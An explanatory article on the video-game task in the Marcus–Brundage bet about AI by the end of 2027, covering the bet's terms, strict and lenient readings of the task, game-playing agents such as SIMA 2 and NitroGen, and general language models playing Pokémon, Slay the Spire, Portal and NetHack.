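# The video-game task in the Marcus–Brundage bet on AI by the end of 2027

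## What does the bet ask of AI, and why video games?

The Marcus–Brundage bet is a public wager on what artificial intelligence will be able to do by the end of 2027. It is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They announced it on 30 December 2024 with a list of ten tasks. The fourth task requires an AI system to learn almost any new video game quickly and then solve original puzzles in it.

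### The terms

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out Marcus and Brundage's bet on ten tasks. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even, though the money is partly symbolic because it goes to charity either way. Both men agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, the G in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

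By their count, four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a film, discussing a novel, writing accurate short biographies and, going by the order of the list, learning a video game. Two require expert ability (writing legal briefs and large bug-free programs). The last four push the limits of the most proficient people: writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In a links post, the blogger Scott Alexander thought Brundage had been too generous to Marcus in accepting Pulitzer- and Nobel-level goals. Brundage can still win if AI fails two tasks, but if those two are the book and the screenplay, AI must succeed at the game task and all the others.

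A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the bet. They have broad discretion and may consult anyone, take months, and rule on how general the successful systems are. Marcus will apparently not be one of them. In a reply, evidently his, under the post he wrote with Brundage, he says that he is not a judge and that he would accept "hard to say", with considerations on each side, as an answer about a point a film's makers left ambiguous.

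The bet also limits specialisation. It does not allow ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks, but it accepts some tailoring to each task, because people also prepare before they write a screenplay. The cost must stay reasonable, and the result must not be a completely bespoke system for one task. An agent that can only play games therefore fits these terms poorly, even if it plays very well. Marcus expects domain-specific models to still outperform general chatbots at video games in 2029, according to *gary marcus 2029 ai predications*, a list of his forecasts.

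The other condition is that the judges ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They do not want a task to fail merely because nobody has attempted it. A judge could therefore count the game task as achieved without a public demonstration that matches its wording exactly, provided the remaining work looked small enough.

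### The harness

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and images and produces text, so it can't operate a game's controls directly. To play, it needs a harness, the software around the model that shows it the game, passes on its moves, and determines what it remembers and which tools it has. A simple harness repeatedly takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, finds a key press in the reply, and passes that to the game. A long game soon produces more history than the model can take in at once, so the harness also has to keep some record, such as the most recent moves or notes the model writes.

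A harness can also read the player's exact position from the game's memory, map the ground already covered, plan a route across it, or supply written advice about a particular game. Each addition does something a human player has to do unaided. With enough of them, the model is following instructions from an engineer who has learned the game, rather than learning it itself.

This is why the tailoring clause matters so much. A screenshot-and-keypress loop can be used for thousands of games, takes little work to build and seems equivalent to handing someone a controller. A harness with a hand-made map of a single game is harder to justify. The bet allows ten person-weeks per task, and the task is "almost any" new game, so the natural reading is that this budget must cover every game the judges try. A team that needs a person-week of engineering for each game would use it up after ten games.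 The terms do not rule out a generous judge allowing ten person-weeks for each game, but "within a few minutes or hours" would then mean little.

### What the words require

The task requires a system to "Learn and master the basics of almost any new video game" in "a few minutes or hours", and to "solve original puzzles in the alternate world of that video game". Nearly every phrase can be read leniently or strictly, and the two readings differ greatly.

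The phrase "almost any" sets how wide a range of games the AI must be able to play. A lenient judge would accept success on most games in a varied sample and excuse a weak genre, such as fast shooters. A strict judge would draw games at random from everything on sale, including real-time and three-dimensional ones, and tolerate perhaps one failure in ten. Speed is the obvious difficulty. In the comments on *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, one trader estimated that a shooter requires reactions within about 300 milliseconds, at a time when the models Claude and Gemini took tens of seconds over each move in Pokémon. On either reading, the right evidence is a sample of games picked by someone other than the AI's developer, with the failures reported. This would also address a reader's objection, raised under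 the original post, that the bet does not address repeatability and so invites cherry-picking. Repeatability matters especially for games because one lucky success, which might be enough for the legal brief task, cannot show that an AI can play almost any game.

The word "new" can be read leniently or strictly. Marcus and Brundage bar the system from reading reviews of films and novels, but they don't bar it from reading walkthroughs of games. On the lenient reading, a game is new if the system has never practised it. This is the usual meaning of a held-out game, which researchers keep out of an agent's training so that they can use it as a test. But a language model may have read a complete guide to a game that it has never played. The strict reading requires a game that is unpublished or came out after the model's training data ends, with web access switched off. Even then, the latest game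 in a long-running series is familiar in almost every respect except its release date. That familiarity seems a fair advantage, since people have it too, as long as the sample also includes games with unfamiliar rules.

"Master" and "the basics" suggest different standards. Someone who has finished the tutorial, knows the controls and can state the goal has arguably learned the basics, and a lenient judge could accept that. "Master" suggests a higher standard, such as playing about as well as an ordinary adult would after the same time, and doing so repeatedly. The bet sets no human baseline, but it implies one by including the task among things expected of ordinary adults. Measuring first-time human players at the same point in the same game would provide that baseline. Neither reading requires the system to finish the game. A model that completes Pokémon after a very long run has in one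 sense gone well beyond the basics, but it has not shown that it learned them quickly.

The time a system takes to learn a game could mean elapsed time or total playing time. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent play at once for two hours and pool what they learn. A lenient judge would count this as two hours, while a strict one would count all two hundred hours of experience, as one trader on Manifold argued the question there should. For a slow language model, elapsed time is the stricter measure. If learning a game takes 5,000 key presses and the model spends 20 seconds on each, it needs about 28 hours, where a person pressing one key a second needs under an hour and a half. The model has then taken longer than "a few hours", even though it made the same number of moves as the person. The most useful evidence would include elapsed time, time inside the game, and number of moves. What the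 system learned before it started the game presumably does not count against it, because the human player also starts with years of experience.

On a lenient reading, "original puzzles" are whatever puzzles the designers put in the game, provided the player has not seen them before. On a strict reading, they have no published solution and depend on how this particular game world works, so a stock answer from another game fails. Judges could create such puzzles by building new levels in a game's editor once the system has learned the basics. The puzzle half of the task is easy to overlook, but a system that races or shoots well has not yet solved a puzzle. Many games contain few puzzles, so the judges may have to invent some.

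### Two stricter questions

Other forecasters have tried to define similar abilities, and their rules cover details that Marcus and Brundage left to the panel. The most similar example is Alexander's question on Manifold. It covers a wide variety of computer games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Programmers may spend days, but not months, connecting the AI to a game, and the AI gets no practice. It must start at least as well as an amateur who has not practised either, which may be very badly, and then improve at a comparable rate. Improving ten times more slowly than the amateur is acceptable, but millions of times more slowly is not. The AI passes if it succeeds on more than half of the games.

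Alexander fixed the connection time, the human comparison, the rate of learning and the pass mark. The bet has no figure for any of these apart from the general budget. The bet looks harder than Alexander's version on breadth, since "almost any" must mean more than half. It may be harder or easier on speed, depending on the game. If a person gets the hang of a game in 30 minutes, Alexander's AI gets five hours, which is still "hours", but if a person needs five hours, the AI gets fifty. Alexander's rules have no separate requirement for puzzles. They also did not fully settle how much help the AI can have. One trader first said that runs like Gemini's in Pokémon hardly counted, because the game is turn-based and the models had so much help, but later suggested that Gemini's elaborate harness might be allowed, since the rules give days for set-up.

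The forecasting site Metaculus took the opposite approach in its question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, naming a single Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in one of its conditions. The system must learn the game from the screen image and standard controls and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Judges would probably agree on whether a system had met that condition. But the game has been well known for decades, so developers can prepare for it, and the condition tests how efficiently a system learns but not how well it copes with something new. The bet's game task does test that, though its criteria are less precise.

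### Where the task came from

Marcus proposed his first list of this kind to Elon Musk, who had said in 2022 that AGI was likely by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) set out five tasks that Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis: understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and formalise mathematical proofs. Four of the five reappear in the bet. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking because they excluded physical action, which would have made the result depend on advances in hardware.

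The 2022 list has no video-game task. Marcus and Brundage trace their tasks to two sets of examples that Marcus offered in 2023 and 2024, so the game task most likely entered then, but the essay that introduced it is hard to identify. The open letter of April 2024, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, in which Marcus challenged Musk again, has no list of tasks, so it was not the source. The nearest forerunner is a 2023 essay, *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, in which Marcus gave examples of things that people could do and machines could not. One was that people learn the rules of games like chess from modest instruction, while language models could not stick to explicit rules.

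Marcus and Brundage gave no separate reason for including video games. What follows is a reconstruction from Marcus's other writing and from earlier research.

In the same 2023 essay, Marcus defined generality as "the ability to cope with new things" and complained that nobody outside the companies knew what their models had trained on. A high score on a familiar test might reflect memory. A new video game addresses both concerns. The player has to discover many of its rules by acting and watching what happens, and a model cannot have memorised a game that did not exist when it trained. Games also need no robot, so with the kitchen task gone, they are the closest task left on the list to coping with an unfamiliar place. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI generalises, also uses games in its newest test, ARC-AGI-3.

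Marcus has held to this view since. In the 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that transfers to novel situations. They consider benchmark scores weak evidence of it because developers increasingly train on the benchmarks or on similar data. They also object that language models depend heavily on people to frame tasks and to check and correct the results. A judge who shared that view would examine the harness closely.

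An older comparison from cognitive science supports the choice of games, whether or not Marcus had it in mind. In 2015 the AI lab DeepMind published the deep Q-network, a neural network that learned dozens of Atari games by trial and error from the screen image and the score. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, compared it with human learning, using the game *Frostbite* as the main example. The player of *Frostbite* hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature falls to zero. The network scored less than a tenth as well as a professional game tester, although it had about 924 hours of play and the tester had about two hours of practice. Later networks overtook the tester, but they too needed hundreds of hours of play.

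Lake and his co-authors also made a point close to the idea of original puzzles. A person who has learned *Frostbite* can immediately take on a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or beating a friend by the smallest margin, while a network that has learned only to raise its score has to train again. Judges could set similar goals as puzzles in games that have none. The comparison applies to the networks of its time, and modern language models learn in a very different way. It explains why learning a game in minutes once looked like a clear dividing line between people and machines, but newer evidence is needed to judge whether it still is one.

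### What Marcus and Brundage have said since

Early forecasters favored Marcus. At one point, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* stood at 83% for Marcus and 17% for Brundage, with 54 people forecasting, but those odds are now out of date. Marcus was fairly careful at the start. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) said with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved.

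Marcus was still citing the ten tasks against optimists in September 2026, when he raised them in reply to Musk's prediction that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). Around the same time, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A Physics Forums thread begun by gleem, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus's first reaction at length. He called the ARC-AGI result "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI, and said he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten tasks, since as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded on one.

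Marcus, who made that tally of zero, is a party to the bet, and his count predates any attempt to use Astra on the list. Brundage appears not to have published a count. Marcus was also counting tasks on which some system had succeeded, while the judges will have to decide which tasks are feasible for about $1 million and ten weeks' work.

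## Can agents trained on many games play one they have never seen?

One way to attempt the task is to train a single agent on many games and hope that what it learns carries over to new ones. The agent sees the same screen images as a human player and returns key presses, mouse movements or controller inputs, so the harness needs little change between games. Most such agents first learn by imitation, using frames from recorded play to predict the player's next input. Some then train by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the game itself and training makes the actions that earned rewards more likely. Researchers then test the agent on a game that was left out of its training.

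Agents trained on many games can now do useful things in games they have never played. They mostly carry over general skills, such as moving around, picking things up and using menus. They do much worse with whatever is specific to the new game, which is what a newcomer has to learn.

### The newest results

The latest gains come from free browser games. *Game2Player* (2026) describes a largely automated system in which one program searches the web for suitable games, a coding agent turns each into a training environment, and two AI players record themselves playing it. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), the system produced 568 environments and 307 hours of play. The survey also reports that training on that play raised the progress of a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from 30.0%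 to 53.1% on GameWorld, a separate benchmark of 34 browser games.

That is a large gain from a modest amount of data, but the score measures how far the agent gets in set tasks, not how many games it has learned. Some of the test games are also new only in a narrow sense, such as the Mario game and the Minecraft clone in *GameWorld* (2026).

A smaller experiment in the same survey isolates transfer better. A model with 4 billion parameters learned from rule-based players of two or three browser games, then played two others it had not seen. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with 19 and 12 for the best competing methods. No method could complete the second task within the 100 steps allowed, so all scored zero and can be compared only on partial progress. On that measure, the model was well ahead in Doodle Jump (39.4% against 24.3%)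 and slightly behind in GeoDash (58.0% against 59.6%). Training on other games clearly helped the model get started, but its advantage later in a game was less consistent.

Trained agents also have an edge in speed. Gamer, another 2026 agent, learned from about 2,400 hours of recorded play before further training. On four public benchmarks, an early version with 8 billion parameters scored 33.9 when the game paused for each decision and 29.5 when it kept running. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 with pauses and 17.6 without. Gamer's lead in real time matters if "almost any" game includes shooters and racing games. Its best results are less relevant to the task because they came from Honkai: Star Rail, a game it had trained on extensively. It reached success rates of 80.0% and 83.6% on two side quests there that it had not practised.

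### SIMA

Much of this work follows a pattern set by Google DeepMind. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional games. The researchers collected human play from more than ten environments, including research environments and commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. SIMA received screen images and a written instruction, such as "go to the spaceship", and controlled the keyboard and mouse. It had no access to the game's internal data, and the commercial games kept running while it chose its next action.

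SIMA learned by imitating recordings of people playing games. In some recordings, one person played while following another's instructions. In others, people played freely and someone added the instructions afterwards. The researchers focused on instructions that a player could carry out within about ten seconds.

To test transfer, the researchers trained separate versions of the agent, each with one environment left out, and then ran each version in the environment it had missed. These agents could go down a hill or grab an object of a named colour, but they fell short on skills specific to the game. Goat Simulator 3 is the cleanest test, because even the agent's image-processing parts had not been trained on that game. The agent did about as well there as one trained on Goat Simulator 3 alone, but that specialist had relatively little training data, so it was a weak baseline.

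Even in No Man's Sky, one of its training games, SIMA succeeded at only 34% of a set of tasks, while experienced players succeeded at 60%.

### SIMA 2

In 2025, DeepMind rebuilt the agent as SIMA 2, based on its Gemini language model. According to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor there, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had failed, and described real-time play from visual input alone as "hard mode".

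*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent made by further training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, on seven commercial games and three research environments. Most of that data is human play paired with instructions. For a smaller set, a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit the recorded actions. DeepMind mixed in non-game data to preserve the model's general knowledge, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The agent writes out its reasoning as it plays. For example, when told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it works out that it needs the red one.

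Gemini's knowledge alone did not produce this ability. Without the game training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable effort on their prompts. Those were 2025 models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the original SIMA's success rate in the training environments and came close to that of experienced players.

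SIMA 2 was tested on two games it had not practiced, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024, so relatively little about it could have reached Gemini's training data, whereas Gemini had plenty of text about Minecraft to draw on. SIMA 2 beat the original SIMA by over 10% in both games, evidently meaning percentage points. Out of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, the original SIMA completed only two (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider), while SIMA 2 completed 26. These figures count the kinds of task each agent completed at least once, so they don't show that SIMA 2 succeeded half the time.

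DeepMind also recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. They received written instructions on the controls and main mechanics, and on their first attempts they completed 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks. The researchers concluded that SIMA 2's initial performance was approaching that of a first-time player, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

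A bigger problem with using these figures to judge the bet is that they leave out how quickly people improve. DeepMind counted only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, after which they were no longer beginners. The bet's video-game task requires this improvement. An agent that matches a person in the first minute could still be far behind after an hour.

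SIMA 2 also played in two less familiar settings, for which DeepMind gave no success rates. One was The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player clears slime from a planet with a suction device. With a person giving instructions, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes and worked out from on-screen prompts that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the device. The other was a set of photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates explorable worlds from a description or image. SIMA 2 could find its way to named objects there, although it had trained only in games and research environments. Although the worlds were new, walking to a mushroom in a forest involves no unfamiliar rules. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a new version of the model that adds sound and more advanced physics, which should make richer tests of this kind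 possible.

### Learning from its own attempts

In the SIMA 2 experiment closest to the bet, the agent practised ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current position. SIMA 2 attempted them, and a second Gemini model scored each attempt from video out of 100, with 50 counting as success. DeepMind then trained the agent on the scored attempts and repeated the process.

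The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours. In a second trial, Gemini chose the practice tasks, focusing on the agent's weak points, including a crafting menu unlike any in the training games. The improved agent could then progress far enough to build a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not do.

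The agent did learn in a held-out game, which counters the complaint that such agents only repeat what they have copied from people. But DeepMind measured the practice in rounds of training, not hours of play, so the result does not establish that the agent learned within "a few minutes or hours". In the shelter test, a person was also still telling the agent what to do next.

In a similar experiment using Genie 3, SIMA 2 practised in generated urban scenes, and its scores then rose on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

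### NitroGen, Game-TARS and Lumine

NVIDIA's NitroGen was trained much more broadly than SIMA 2 and has a much simpler design. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 hours of online video covering more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that showed a picture of the player's controller with the pressed buttons lit up, so that software could recover the inputs. The agent uses a single frame to produce the next 16 controller actions. It takes no instructions and cannot plan ahead.

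The researchers tested the model on two unseen games. For each, they left the game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical model trained only on those recordings. Averaged over different amounts of data, the earlier training on other games improved task completion by 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

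With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the improvement was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains, so if the model without broad training completed 40% of the combat tasks, the model with it would complete about 61%.

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) achieved a more impressive headline result, with close to human-level generalisation in web games it had not seen. It also doubled the previous best success rate in Minecraft and beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in tests on shooter games. Magne and colleagues put its training data at 20,000 hours. Web games usually have simple controls and short rounds, so a near-human result there does not guarantee one in a long commercial game.

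*Lumine* (2025), also from ByteDance, provides narrow evidence about longer games. Its developers trained the agent in one open-world game, Genshin Impact, and it then completed long story missions in Wuthering Waves and Honkai: Star Rail without further training. Both games have menus and quests similar to Genshin Impact's and usually mark the next objective on screen, so Lumine had less to discover than it would in a game of another genre.

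The NitroGen figures show large gains on common skills and almost none on game-specific ones, which matches what DeepMind saw in the first SIMA. A controlled study that Luo and colleagues describe suggests why. Its researchers varied the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model across 120 training runs. Early in training, agents learned to handle the interface, which helped them in games of all kinds. Later gains came from knowledge of particular worlds and carried over only to similar ones. Greater variety helped with related games but did little for very different ones. If this holds at larger scale, adding more games to the training data will not be enough for an agent to play "almost any" game, and it will have to learn game-specific skills while it plays.

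### Rules, goals and puzzles

Most of these tests give the agent its goal. An agent told to "gather wood" can succeed without working out the game's aim, which objects matter or what kills the player. A larger Gemini model can partly replace the human instructor by watching the game, keeping written notes and instructing SIMA 2. But DeepMind demonstrated this pairing on tasks that a user had set, such as building a campfire from a diagram, and did not test whether it could discover the aim of a new game.

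*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes training closer to a newcomer's situation. During reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter model receives only a general instruction to discover the controls and make progress. The method needs a score that changes often enough to reward the model, and only 395 of the 2,522 browser games its developers considered passed their filter. Many commercial games have no such score.

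Whether fine-tuning counts as learning a game depends on where the data comes from. The bet doesn't forbid changing a model's weights, and practice changes a human player too. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA would be a fair way to learn if it fitted into a few hours. NitroGen's 30 hours of recordings are harder to accept, even if a computer could process them quickly, because other people must first have learned the game and recorded themselves playing it. A game released yesterday would have no such recordings, and making them for each new game might violate the bet's limit on tailoring.

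There is even less evidence on original puzzles. DeepMind sorted SIMA 2's tasks into skills such as navigation, construction and combat, with no category for puzzles. NitroGen's developers list puzzle-solving among the challenges in their benchmark but report no separate score for it. NitroGen also reacts to one frame at a time, which makes it badly suited to puzzles that need several planned steps.

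*Witness* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which a model trained on interactive puzzle games was tested on boards kept out of its training. Its improvement on the training boards carried over to the new ones, which shows that a trained agent can do more than memorise solutions. The test resembles playing new levels that a judge has built in a game's editor. However, the model had already trained on the rules of those games, so it did not have to work them out.

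## How well do general language models play Pokémon and other commercial games?

General-purpose language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, unlike agents trained on recorded play, rely mostly on what they have learned from text and images, and they reason in words before each move. In 2025 they needed a lot of help to finish Pokémon. By autumn 2026 they were finishing long, difficult games with far less human help, though usually more slowly than a person would. Most of those games are old and have many published guides, so these successes are weaker evidence of how well the models cope with new games.

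### How a model plays Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, near-identical role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy, became the usual test for language models. The player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and trains them for turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, and the main story ends with battles against the game's strongest trainers. The game mostly waits for the player's input, so a model can play even if it responds slowly.

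The blogger Qingze Hu describes the playing loop in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* (2026). Hu connected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness of about 800 lines of code. On each turn, the model received a screenshot and its own notes. It reasoned about what was on the screen and chose a short sequence of buttons, such as five presses of "up" to walk along a corridor. The harness entered them, waited for the picture to settle and took the next screenshot. Every 20 turns, the model summarised its progress, and the harness discarded the old images and messages, keeping only the summary and the notes.

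The notes let a model learn during a game. Early on, Fable 5 walked into a ledge, found a way round it and wrote down that it could cross ledges only downwards. It had no more trouble with them. But a wrong note can mislead a model. In one of Hu's earlier tests, a small model wrote that it could not move in any direction, then relied on that note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

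### From three badges to complete games

In February 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a basic memory, the screen image, and commands for pressing buttons and moving around the screen in Pokémon Red. The model won three badges, as Futurism reported, whereas Claude 3.5 had stalled in the starting town. According to Hu, Claude 3.7 took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

Poor vision was a large part of the problem. According to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, the project's creator, David Hershey, had to add an overlay to the screen and let Claude read the game's memory because it often misread the pixel art. *Research Notes*, which describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same game, also called the models' vision of it very bad. It expressed reluctance to pay about $1,500 for the 50,000 steps Claude might need to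 get through a single early cave.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with help from a harness, the software that connected it to the game. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the harness read data from the game's memory and laid some of it over the screenshot. The model could also call on two copies of itself with specialised instructions. One planned routes, and the other solved boulder puzzles in a cave late in the game, using a description of how the boulders move. Another copy reviewed the play every 25 turns and pointed out mistakes, according to a description reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

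Gemini did the route planning and puzzle solving itself, but a person had decided which skills the game needed and had explained the puzzle's rules, which is much of what the bet requires the AI to work out. The developer also kept revising the harness in response to the model's difficulties. Later in 2025, Gemini finished two more Pokémon games, Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August and Crystal in November. By then it was writing some of its own helpers and scripts during play.

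GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. A step here is evidently one decision by the model, which can cover many button presses. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. These totals can't be used to rank the models, because a step covers a different amount of play in each harness.

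In June 2026, Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours of play, according to AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). A typical person needs about 25 hours. Anthropic described the harness as minimal, giving the model raw screenshots but no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which gives no time or step count.

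Anthropic did not publish its harness, but Hu's independent run makes the claim credible. Fable 5, using only screenshots and notes, won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The full 2,000 turns took 6 hours 45 minutes and covered what Hu estimates would take a human two and a half to three hours. At that pace, the whole game would take roughly 56 to 68 hours, close to Cotra's figure. The simpler harness matters more for the bet than the faster time because it contains almost nothing specific to Pokémon.

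### Playing from memory

Hu noticed that Fable 5's reasoning described events before they happened in the game. At turn 78, the model wrote a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city and deliver it, 141 turns before the game mentioned the item. It also correctly predicted which creature its rival was about to choose. Hu had told it not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but this had little effect.

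This is data contamination, meaning that the test material or its answers were in the model's training data. Pokémon is an extreme case because people have been writing guides to these games for decades. Switching off web access doesn't help if the model learned the route in training. Finishing FireRed shows that a model can read the screen, carry out a plan and recover from mistakes over many hours, but it is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the plan itself.

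Hu then tried to measure how much the memory helped. In *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), the same model used the same harness to play Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game that was probably almost absent from its training data. After 2,000 turns and 8 hours 43 minutes, it had covered what Hu estimates a person would in 40 to 60 minutes. That is about nine to thirteen times slower than a person, compared with two to three times slower in FireRed. The model's output described it as "blocked" 905 times, up from 264.

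The model did learn. It lost to another recruit, wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its team and won. It worked out that it could surf on light blue water but not on dark. It was much worse at navigating. It walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and five hours later, when it had to go there for a quest, it couldn't find the building again.

As Hu acknowledges, the comparison is not a clean experiment. Each game was run only once, and the fan-made game starts in a confusing warehouse. Two other runs complicate the explanation. Fable 5 spent 763 turns on Pokémon Crystal and never got past an early route, despite starting over several times. Yet *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that it played Sapphire faster than FireRed. Crystal and Sapphire are both official games with many published guides, so either the model remembered Crystal less exactly,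 as Hu believes, or the layout of a particular map matters a great deal. Even so, the Team Rocket run is closer to the bet's task than any completed Pokémon game. If anything, it overstates how well the model would do at that task, since the menus, battles and most of the rules were already familiar.

### Newer games

Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of how a model handles a new game. The player climbs a tower, fighting turn-based battles with a deck of cards and adding new cards along the way. The game came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page gives as 16 February 2026. According to OpenAI, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's daily challenges. The challenge was randomised, so the model could not have memorised the sequence of fights. The model used Codex, OpenAI's general agent software, which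 can operate a computer, to play the game.

That run meets several of the strict conditions, since it involved a recent commercial game, a general-purpose harness and a situation the model had not seen. But it is a single success with no reported failure rate. The game is a sequel, so years of strategy advice for the original carry over to it. Language models are also far better suited to reading cards and planning turns than to finding their way around a town.

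Results from longer testing are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI streamed GPT-5.6 Sol beating the first Slay the Spire, also through Codex, although Cotra understood its score to be far below that of the best human players. She also cites the Agentic STS project, whose agents used a harness highly optimised for the game. They won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Beginners often lose their first few runs, so winning six in ten without that harness would have shown more than "the basics".

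Baba Is You is more relevant to the bet's puzzle requirement. Its rules appear in the level as words on blocks, such as "wall is stop", and the player changes the rules by pushing the blocks. Piotr Migdał and Piotr Grabowski showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating the first stages. This is a modest result, because early stages teach the basic idea and solutions to all the original levels have been online for years.

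Christopher Chedeau, a programmer who blogs as vjeux, has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat Gambonanza, a turn-based game inspired by chess. He chose it partly because it doesn't demand much speed or eyesight. He first beat it in about two hours. The AI must play without human input, seeing only the screen and using only the mouse. Entrants may build any harness that contains no game-specific logic, and the AI may search the web, but not for help with Gambonanza. If guides to the game get into training data, Chedeau can switch to a different game.

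Those rules are a good model for the bet's judges, although success at one game can't show that a system can play a wide range of games. Chedeau appears not to have announced a winner. This is weak evidence that the challenge is hard, since few people may have entered.

### Portal and NetHack

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished two games that are much harder to navigate or survive than Pokémon. The first was Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens linked doorways on walls and floors to cross gaps and reach exits. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze gave the model control of the game without a walkthrough, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*. The harness froze the game whenever the model needed to think. The technology site tbreak reported that the run cost $571 and took almost 24 hours, of which about two were active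 play. The model also received the player's coordinates, which a person would not have.

Astra's Portal run is the best evidence so far that a general model can handle spatial puzzles in a commercial 3D game. But Portal dates from 2007 and its solutions are easy to find, so Astra may have been trained on some of them. The run easily meets the bet's time limit of "a few minutes or hours" if judges count the two hours of play, but not if they count the full day.

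Later that month, Astra won NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death is permanent. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, calls it the first recorded win by a language-model agent, as far as he can determine. The win came on the third attempt and took 37,140 game turns. NetHack generates new levels for every run, so no walkthrough could have supplied the route. But Astra had extensive reference material, including the game's source code, so it did not have to work out the rules as a newcomer would.

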